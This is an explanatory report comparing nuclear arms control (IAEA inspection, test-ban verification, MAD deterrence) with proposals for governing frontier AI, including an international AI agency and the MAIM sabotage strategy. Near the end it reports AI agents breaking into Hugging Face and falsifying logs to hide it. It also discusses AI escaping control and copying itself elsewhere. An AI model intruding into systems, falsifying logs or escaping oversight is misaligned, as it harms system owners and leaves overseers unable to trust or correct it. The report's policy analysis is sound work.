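*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, lists both this trade-off and the difficulty of proving a negative among the main challenges, but holds that verification may be workable.

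Other states also need to learn of a forbidden run early, because a report that arrives after the developer has trained the model and copied it comes too late to serve as a warning. Daley therefore wants chips to report during training, with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious results and penalties agreed in advance.

Even if a system worked as designed, governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept, as they did in 1963. Opponents of a full test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was true, but how easy it was depended on the rock, the cost of digging and the other traces it would leave. Opponents assumed the conditions that made cheating easiest and said any remaining chance of it was too much. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to argue the same way about hidden data centres and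 divided training runs. Some of their objections will identify real flaws, and others will be attempts to kill the agreement.

He proposes that experts from rival countries test monitoring systems together before their governments take fixed positions. They would use agreed assumptions about how a state might cheat and publish the range of uncertainty in their results. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Seismologists could take that long because the physics of earthquakes did not change while they worked, whereas an AI group would have to revise its tests every few months.

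## Would an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency work for AI?

Experts from rival states can work out together how to verify a commitment, but an organization then has to employ inspectors over the long term and report states that break their commitments. The IAEA does this for nuclear material. It grew out of "Atoms for Peace", a speech to the United Nations in December 1953 in which President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material to an international agency for use in power stations, medicine and farming. This asked far less of the superpowers than the 1946 plan had, since they would keep their weapons and most of their material. The IAEA's statute came into force in 1957.

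The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute gives it two tasks. Afina and Lewis (2023) explain in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the agency promotes peaceful nuclear technology and tries to ensure that nobody uses it for military ends. It was doing both on 14 September 2026, when it forecast that nuclear capacity could more than triple by 2060, partly to power AI, and its director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that oversight of Iran had got worse, according to the Brazilian news report *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026). Promotion gave states a reason to let inspectors in, because a country without reactors had little to gain from an agency that only policed them, although one might also expect it to make the agency go easy on the states that use the technology.

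The inspectorate is small for what it covers, and cost about $150 million in 2022. In October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities in the previous year, and that the agency had drawn conclusions about 179 states (Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*). That is about ten days per facility. If each day counts one inspector's work, about 38 inspectors were in the field on an average day.

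The agency's inspectors cannot seize material or close a plant. If they find a breach, they report it to the agency's 35-state board. A board that finds non-compliance "shall report" it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, according to the statute quoted in ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The board can also cut off the agency's technical help. Anything stronger is up to the Security Council, where a binding decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.

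### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq joined the NPT and accepted safeguards. Through the 1980s inspectors visited the reactors and fuel it had declared at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre, and found the accounts in order. Iraqi scientists were meanwhile working on uranium enrichment in other buildings, some on the same site, that inspectors had no routine right to enter. Other governments learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991 and the Security Council ordered it to open everything to inspectors.

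The Additional Protocol of 1997 was the remedy, but it came forty years after the agency's statute, and states may decline it. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021, stopping both times when a dispute with Western governments worsened.

In North Korea the inspectors did detect cheating. In 1992 they analysed samples from its nuclear centre and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. They asked to see two sites that seemed to hold waste from this work. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency's board reported the country to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no penalty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, and inspectors monitored the freeze. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors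 and in January 2003 left the treaty. The board reported it again, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

Better inspection rights would have helped in Iraq but would have made little difference in North Korea. The agency reached the right conclusion there within months of its first visit, but the states with the power to act could not agree on what to do.

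### Iran since June 2025

By 2025 inspectors had spent about seven years asking Iran to explain uranium traces at places it had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance, and the same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the 13th, but Israel began bombing that day and the visit never took place. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

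The Iranian news site Tabnak published what it presents as the agency's latest report under the title *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). According to this text, the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, though the agency holds that no state may suspend a safeguards agreement. In September the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. When the board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium in November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

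The board had found Iran in non-compliance but three times put off reporting it to the Security Council. It finally did so on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstentions. The Council is not expected to take concrete action because Russia and China can veto it, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The board had last used this procedure against Iran in 2006, when the great powers still agreed. The Council then ordered Iran to halt some nuclear work and later passed several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

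Iran says the bombing has made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". In November its deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could not enter them until the war had ended for good and Iran's other conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. The agency reported on 13 November that it could not rule out that declared material had been diverted (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*), but this is not evidence that Iran diverted any. Before the first strikes, the agency put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. It now believes that more than 200 kg is at one site and cannot say what happened to the rest.

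The attacks damaged Iran's enrichment plants and ended most outside knowledge of its uranium. In a June 2026 statement, Grossi spoke of the conflict's "detrimental effect" on safeguards (IAEA, 2026). Other governments may conclude that admitting inspectors does not protect a country from attack and might even help an attacker choose targets.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, draws a narrower lesson from Iran, which was bombed even though hardly anyone disputed the agency's main conclusions about it. He thinks the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018, might have prevented the crisis had it survived. The deal set agreed limits that inspectors could check, and Iran got relief from sanctions for keeping to them. Without such a deal, an agency can still report facts, but it has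 nothing to offer a state in return for complying and little to threaten it with.

### Four ways to copy it

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known proposal for an AI agency. They suggested that an international authority oversee any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as compute. It would require audits, inspect systems, test them against safety standards, and restrict how widely developers could deploy them. Each country would still decide questions such as what an AI may say. The authority would carry out inspections as the IAEA does, but it could also restrict deployment, whereas the IAEA cannot order a state to switch off a reactor. The proposal was only a few paragraphs long, and they did not say what would happen to a government that refused.

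Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" copies Eisenhower's bargain instead. As Hatz summarises it, member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to states that stayed out. The benefits are meant to make restraint worthwhile for countries that will never lead in AI. If a member uses a model on somebody else's servers, the supplier can withdraw access when the member breaks the rules, much as a fuel supplier can stop shipping fuel, but nobody can take back the model's weights once a member has them. However, a country that accepts only hosted access remains dependent on the supplier, and may want its own chips for that reason.

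Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify jurisdictions rather than companies. It would check whether each government's rules for civilian AI met an agreed standard and whether the government enforced them. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell chips to those jurisdictions. Civil aviation works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and other governments can restrict flights from a country that does it badly. These trade penalties would not need a Security Council vote. But they would hurt a small exporter far more than the United States or China, and the proposal excludes military AI.

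Emery-Xu and colleagues take the NPT as a model. A few advanced states would keep the most powerful systems, stop them from spreading, and accept norms on how to use them. According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that this arrangement could divide the world into those who have the technology and those who don't, a complaint that states without nuclear weapons have made about the NPT for decades. They also revive the 1946 idea of international control, but concede that it would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

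All four plans face a difficulty that the IAEA mostly avoided. The IAEA mainly inspects states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT voluntarily let its inspectors into some civilian plants, but it has no authority over their arsenals. The most dangerous AI work probably takes place in the leading countries, so an AI agency would have to inspect American and Chinese developers to be useful. If it reported either country to the Security Council, both governments could veto any action.

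The IAEA has mainly checked weaker states, often with the great powers' backing, which weakens its record as evidence for an AI agency. Afina and Lewis call that record extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq, and in 2023 they counted Iran as a success so far.

### The objections and how far the replies go

AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. It adds that a bomb's value is nearly all or nothing, since even one old, crude weapon changes a country's position in the world. A mediocre AI model changes very little and a better one changes a bit more, so an AI agency has no obvious line to police.

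That is true of AI so far, but regulators often have to set a threshold on a continuous scale. The IAEA's own "significant quantity" of plutonium is a judgement that critics dispute. The more serious problem is that AI is useful almost everywhere, so a threshold set too low would subject every hospital and bank to inspection. Brundage would avoid this by limiting the agency to the largest data centres. It would check that nobody removed chips or smuggled out model weights, and would audit the systems against common safety standards.

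He also argues that the supply of computing is easier to monitor than nuclear technology, because there is only one TSMC and one ASML but there are nine nuclear powers. This comparison isn't quite fair, because TSMC and ASML are suppliers, while the nuclear powers are states that got what they wanted from their suppliers. It would be fairer to compare TSMC and ASML with the firms that can make centrifuges or reactor parts. There has always been more than one such firm, so the supply of chips is still unusually concentrated by comparison, for now.

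The leading role of private companies in AI may be less of an obstacle to such an agency than it looks. The IAEA makes its agreements with governments, but companies own many of the reactors it visits, and their governments require them to admit inspectors. Perry World House, writing about military AI, calls the private-sector obstacle real but "frequently overstated". Because the technology is commercial, many of its standards and testing methods are already public, so negotiators can refer to them more easily than to those of a secret weapons programme.

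Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, points out that Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, who cite the tests as proof of responsible conduct. He asks why assurance available to two countries should not be available to the other 191. One reason is that a developer shares its secrets more readily with its own government than with an international staff that includes citizens of rival countries. Because the tests are voluntary, a company may also refuse one when outsiders most need it.

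Afina and Lewis see disagreement about the danger as a basic difference from the nuclear case. After Hiroshima, nobody could doubt what a nuclear bomb did. In 2023 they saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, and they thought talk of such a risk was drawing attention away from the harm AI was already doing to minorities, people in poorer countries and other vulnerable groups. They preferred national regulation like that for medicines, with staged releases and audits, and an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to collect the evidence.

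Some of this is now out of date. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. This is good evidence that developers can lose control of advanced systems for a time, but much weaker evidence that such a loss would become a catastrophe, so it doesn't settle the existing disagreement about that risk.

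Brundage replies that governments might settle on minimum standards even while disputing how likely the risks are, because almost nobody wants AI to escape human control or to make biological weapons easier to build. He admits that such rules tend towards the lowest common denominator and cover only the worst risks. Boudreaux, in Hatz's review, is more pessimistic. He argues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw that they both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He doubts that the major powers will reach a broad AI agreement before they share an idea of what stability in AI would look like. On this view, a consensus among scientists would not be enough unless it also persuaded the American and Chinese governments.

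The hardest objection to answer is probably that AI could change too quickly for such an agency to respond. Brundage applies to AI the idea of breakout time, the interval between a state's decision to build a bomb and its having one. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time to negotiate. He thinks some dangerous changes in AI might take hours, minutes or even seconds, while others might take months, and nobody yet knows which. The IAEA's board took fifteen months after its finding on Iran to report to the Security Council. By Epoch AI's estimate, open models trail closed ones by only four months, so during a similar delay they could catch up with several generations of closed models.

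Brundage also expects a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could keep track of the ten largest data centres, each of which costs billions, but tracking the top hundred would be much harder. They might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up its work. He compares this to Iran, where the United States and Israel could both see the enrichment plants but apparently disagreed about the country's intentions. He hopes that AI systems might eventually do some of the auditing, fast enough to keep up. Rivals would then have to agree on whose AI to trust, and nobody has shown that they could.

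### What exists at the end of 2026

The UN has bodies that study and discuss AI, but none that inspects it. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a first global assessment in July 2026, and governments, companies and campaigners met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is close to what Afina and Lewis recommended. Daily Sabah's *World should not let AI 'vibe-code' future of humanity* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres said at the Geneva meeting that he would ask the General Assembly for a Global Fund for AI, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing in poorer countries. The fund would resemble the IAEA's technical assistance, except that countries would not have to accept inspections in return.

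Accascina complains that the UN deals only with the effects of AI and has no presence where developers build it. He gives the example of Anthropic's most capable model, which an American export-control order took offline for everyone. Two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed about a hundred American institutions to use it. Other governments had no part in either decision.

The United States and China have meanwhile set up something closer to the 1963 hotline than to the IAEA. After their summit in September, they announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They could not agree on a name for the talks, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In November the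 US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the work had begun and he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told VOA that for the channel to work, both governments would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and probably some technical staff. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. A warning channel can work between governments that distrust each other because neither has to admit inspectors, but each side learns only what the other chooses to tell it.

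In late September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. An external auditor might do some of an inspector's work, but the accord is not legally enforceable and gives other countries no right to see the auditor's findings.

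The table compares these arrangements with the IAEA.

| Arrangement | Who looks inside? | What does it offer other countries? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | International inspectors with treaty rights | Technical help | A report to the Security Council |
| UN panel and dialogue | Nobody | Evidence and a forum; a fund is only proposed | Nothing |
| British and American testing institutes | Government testers, if the company agrees | Nothing directly | No international procedure |
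| US–China dialogue | Nobody | A warning, for the two members only | Talks between them |
| White House accord | An external auditor | Nothing | No legal penalty |

In September the leaders of Norway and Finland called for an international institution that could set standards, help with verification, and bring states together when AI systems passed certain levels of capability. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The appeal had 22 signatories, including Germany, Spain and the European Commission, and did not ask anyone to slow AI development. Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France and Italy did not sign. Without the United States and China, the body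 could set standards and pool expertise, but it would have no right to enter most of the leading AI laboratories.

In late November, Guterres asked governments at an AI safety summit in Barbados for a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He wanted safeguards in place within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency was created almost four years after Eisenhower's speech, even with both superpowers taking part, and Guterres leaves office in December. Governments might agree on a statement of principles by his deadline, but they are very unlikely to have inspectors at work by then.

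The French president, Emmanuel Macron, offered the most practical idea about enforcement at the summit. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026), he said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a "Paris Call for AI Security", and argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they could sell in a market. His proposal resembles that of Trager and colleagues, but applies to companies rather than jurisdictions. Europe could start without a Security Council vote, and an American company that wanted European customers would have a reason to comply. The threat of exclusion from the market would have much less effect on a military laboratory, or on a company that kept its most dangerous model for its own use.

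## Could rivals deter each other from building dangerous AI?

The nuclear superpowers never relied on an agency to keep them from attacking each other. Each relied on being able to hit back.

Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, exists when two states can each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Enough of the victim's weapons must survive, and the victim must detect the attack, know who launched it, and be able to retaliate. The attacker must also believe that the retaliation will come and will get through. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that both governments understood these conditions, and that nuclear weapons do nothing until someone launches them.

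A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, shows why survival matters so much. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the victim's whole arsenal, V what the attacker would gain from that, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of the attack. Attacking pays on average only if

πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0, so V must exceed [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π.

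If we ignore I and set D at 100, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of working is worthwhile for any gain above about 11. At 10 per cent the gain must exceed 900, and at 1 per cent it must exceed 9,900. It is hard to think of any gain that a government would value at 99 times the loss of its own cities.

This explains why neither side launched a surprise attack, but not how either could use nuclear threats over something smaller, such as missiles in Cuba. Carrying out such a threat would have been suicidal, so it was hard to see why anyone would believe it. Thomas Schelling's answer, in a phrase Kluth quotes, was a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state takes a step that makes war more likely without deciding to start one.

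Suppose two states value what they are disputing at 10 and would each lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Neither would choose war, but if one takes a step that carries a 2 per cent chance of it, the other loses 20 on average by standing firm and only 10 by giving way. The state that took the step runs the same risk, so each hopes the other will give way first. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba worked partly like this. It led to confrontations between American ships and Soviet submarines, one of which came close to firing a nuclear torpedo, and neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev fully controlled what the crews would do.

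### From retaliation to sabotage

"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) proposes an AI counterpart to MAD, called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that a state with sole access to superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including defences that would stop nuclear retaliation. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished, starting with covert interference and moving up, if necessary, to open cyberattacks and military strikes. If every power expected this, none would seek dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja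 most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation of AI without people.

The three also wanted governments to make this standoff safer. Rivals would discuss in advance which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would open data centres to some form of inspection and build them far from cities.

MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had proposed something similar in 2023. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he wanted the members of a treaty halting frontier AI to be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. The simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, because each state acts on its own fears.

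MAIM is less like MAD than its name suggests, because it relies on preventing a project rather than punishing an attack. Under MAD, a government can wait until missiles are in the air, because its submarines will survive to retaliate. Under MAIM, it has to act on a forecast before a superintelligence exists, since the owner might by then be able to block any strike. At that stage, the builder can plausibly say that it is only making better software. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to strike first.

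Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference. They compare MAIM with American pre-emptive efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say it should be judged by that standard. This gives them a good answer to part of Wildeford and Delaney's critique, that a victim might not know who had attacked it or be able to retaliate. Sabotage can deter even then, provided the builder expects its project to fail. But anonymous sabotage leaves the builder unsure who objects and what would satisfy them, and the builder might blame the wrong country.

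The history of pre-emptive action against nuclear programmes is not very encouraging for its use between great powers. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when their programmes were attacked. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme even between 1945 and 1949, when Moscow could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons either.

MAIM also depends on a disputed forecast, that superintelligence would let its owner escape nuclear retaliation. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) argues that AI, combined with better sensors and drones, already makes it easier to track and destroy targets that survive by moving or hiding, including submarines and many missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of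 an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney expects that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal might still leave dozens of warheads. If Delaney and Fearon are right, a country that fell behind in AI would be safer than it feared. Its leaders would then have less reason to attack a rival's data centres, but only if they believed they were safer. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack.

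### How often would sabotage have to succeed?

Suppose a rival has a 0.5 chance of detecting the project in time, and that sabotage then works with probability 0.6. It stops the project

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3,

or 30 per cent of the time. Whether that deters the builder depends on the stakes. Let G be the builder's gain if the project succeeds and C its loss if sabotage stops it, both compared with not trying. The threat deters a builder that goes by averages only if

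0.3C > 0.7G, so C must be more than 2.3 times G.

The table gives the same calculation for other probabilities.

| Chance of detection in time | Chance that sabotage then works | Project stopped | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 30% | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 54% | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.11 |

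If success would bring lasting dominance and sabotage would destroy some equipment and a year's work, C is a small fraction of G, and only the conditions in the bottom rows come close to deterring anyone. Repeated sabotage has a limited benefit because the rival fails to find the project half the time. Three independent attempts would have a 94 per cent chance of stopping a project the rival had found, but they would raise the overall chance of stopping a project only from 30 to 47 per cent.

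The loss may be smaller still if sabotage only delays the work. MIRI points out that developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. It also reports on tabletop exercises in which players acting as the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but didn't stop either. MIRI admits this is a limited sample, and players in a game may behave differently from governments.

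The calculation also assumes that a state loses nothing by holding back, which is true only if its rival holds back too. Suppose restraint leaves a 50 per cent chance that the rival wins, and that being dominated is as bad as dominating is good. Restraint is then worth −0.5G, and C must be more than four times G for holding back to be the better choice. Any such arrangement would therefore probably need a way for each side to see that the other had stopped.

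Other considerations make deterrence easier. Governments are often risk-averse, and MIRI thinks a high chance of losing a huge investment or starting a conflict might put leaders off even when the gamble is worth taking on average. A rival could also raise C by threatening to attack things unrelated to AI. But that would shift the threat from denial (making the project fail) to punishment (making the builder suffer for trying), which MIRI expects to be more likely to escalate.

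Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The threat might steer such a state towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the state still refused all talks and inspections, other governments would learn something about its intentions. This is reasonable, but weaker than the original claim that no power would dare to try.

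### What a rival could see

A detection chance of 0.5 is an invented figure, and critics doubt that governments would foresee even large changes. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress because new algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Work on superintelligence might also be spread across many laboratories and advance in sudden bursts. Spies who can monitor a project can usually steal from it too, so its builder may treat monitoring as an attempt to get ahead.

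False alarms could be as dangerous as missed projects. Suppose a country runs 20 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. A rival's analysts have a 50 per cent chance of recognising the real bid and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly raising the alarm over each of the other projects. On average they will raise 0.5 correct alarms and 0.95 false ones, so about two in three alarms will be false. If the analysts lowered their standard of proof to miss fewer real bids, they would also raise more false alarms.

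Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence. States that can't see what a rival is doing will be tempted to attack early with or without MAIM, and agreed procedures would at least reduce the confusion. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, which would give rivals time to notice. They have a fair point that the fear would exist without MAIM, but if a government has declared sabotage as its policy, officials who receive an ambiguous report will be under more pressure to act on it.

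Even with perfect information, a government would still have to decide when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but developers can automate AI research gradually. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages may already have begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. A government that made automated research its red line would have to specify how much automation was too much, while its rival kept automating a little more. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". MIRI adds that a rival's last chance to intervene would come at about the point when a laboratory is fully automated.

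Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can deter without precise thresholds. American generals have suggested that a cyberattack could bring a nuclear response if it were destructive enough, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Mild sabotage could also warn a rival that it had gone too far. The cyberattack example only partly supports them, because both governments would know that a power grid had gone down, whereas with AI they might disagree about whether anything had happened.

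The proposal's threat of sabotage was meant to persuade states to accept inspections, which would make thresholds easier to monitor. MIRI finds this circular, because a state must be able to see violations before it can make a believable threat over them, but would gain that ability only after the threat had worked. MIRI would set the threshold earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Those activities are easier to observe, but a limit on them would also hold back useful AI.

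### Exposed data centres and the risk of war

Sabotage is most plausible while frontier training takes place in huge data centres. Wildeford and Delaney think developers might spread the work over many sites or move it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the hardware costs billions, gives off too much heat to bury easily, and would take so long to protect that the builder would fall behind. These obstacles may last for some years, but they will shrink if developers keep learning to do the same training with fewer chips. Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to get through a dangerous period until states can establish something easier to verify.

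MAIM would require each country to leave some of its most valuable industrial property open to attack. The ABM Treaty similarly left cities undefended, but each side's surviving missiles protected them. To protect data centres in the same way, a government would have to threaten retaliation for any attack on them. Baum and colleagues propose roughly this in a work that Hatz reviews, because they think such threats might let rival AI powers coexist. Their proposal is closer to MAD than MAIM is, and it would make MAIM's threats much harder to believe.

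Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy document left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which they call "dangerously unstable".

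In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluated MAIM soon after it appeared. According to Mazarr, they feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other in near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja object that critics have mistaken self-defence for aggression, since the threat to everyone else comes from the bid for total dominance. They also expect attitudes to change, as they did towards MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Even if both points are true, the first strike on a data centre could still start a war, particularly if it came before attitudes had changed.

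Schelling's argument applies here too. A limited attack on a data centre raises the risk of a war that neither side wants. That risk might persuade the builder to stop, but it might equally persuade the rival not to attack. The outcome would depend on who was more willing to run the risk, and each side might believe its survival was at stake.

Delaney later estimated how likely each step of the argument was. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then respond with attacks that delayed American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance of all three happening. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and he treats the steps as largely independent while acknowledging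 that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. Still, with a one-in-four chance, both governments have reason to prepare for such a crisis, but neither can rely on MAIM to prevent a race.

Mazarr's alternative is to make AI infrastructure harder to attack. The United States and China would promise not to strike each other's AI projects, keep roughly level in AI, and disperse and protect their data centres. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Resilience restores something like a secure second strike, since no single attack could disable either side. MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable, so a government can't fully pursue both policies.

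Whether data centres should be resilient depends largely on how quickly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small, uneven steps, none of which would let one country disarm the rest. If superintelligence arrives suddenly instead, resilient data centres would make a dangerous project harder to stop.

### A system its maker cannot control

Deterrence works on people who fear the consequences of a decision, so it offers little protection against an AI system that escapes the control of a developer who thought it was safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were built with OpenAI's models, were not carrying out a government's plan, so no threat against a government would have stopped them. Kluth points out that the players in Cold War games were all people, who have an instinct to avoid catastrophe that AI models may lack.

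Rendall and colleagues count loss of control as a third danger of an AI race, alongside the older dangers of losing the race and provoking a war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also models this danger. If the leader builds a system it cannot control, the country in second place suffers the full disaster too, even though it did nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, think a recursion carries a heightened risk of losing control because people would supervise so little of it. They also think even a builder's allies would have reason to stop one. Sabotage could keep the builder from finishing the system, but it would be much less useful afterwards, when the system might have copied itself elsewhere. MAIM also would not necessarily restrain two rivals who advanced together, because neither would be making a bid for dominance. Either might still build a system it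 could not control.

The threat of sabotage could also make an accident more likely. A developer that expected sabotage might work in secret, keep outside evaluators away and skip tests to finish before anyone found out. If sabotage instead led both countries to slow down, their researchers would have more time to learn how to control dangerous AI systems.

A leader who took the danger seriously enough would need no threat from abroad. Suppose a finished superintelligence had a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, and that this would be ten times as bad for the builder as success would be good. The average result of finishing it would be

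0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1,

so the builder would do better to stop even if nobody else could touch the project. A leader who put the chance of escape at 1 per cent would expect a gain of 0.89 and carry on. The two leaders would be looking at the same machine, and the more confident one would be the more likely to build it.

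## What did nuclear accidents and near misses teach about running complex systems?

A nuclear deterrent has to be ready to fire, which makes it possible to fire by mistake. Military planners want a nuclear weapon to work every time the proper authority orders it and never at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that help with one demand often hurt the other. A coded lock that keeps a thief from using a weapon can also stop a crew that has a valid order but has lost contact with whoever holds the code.

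### Locks, keys and custody

At first the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, stored the nuclear cores of American bombs apart from the rest of the weapons, so the armed forces could not use a bomb without the commission's help. During the 1950s the government gave most of the weapons to the armed forces, because a surprise attack would have left no time to fetch the cores, and newer designs had the core sealed inside.

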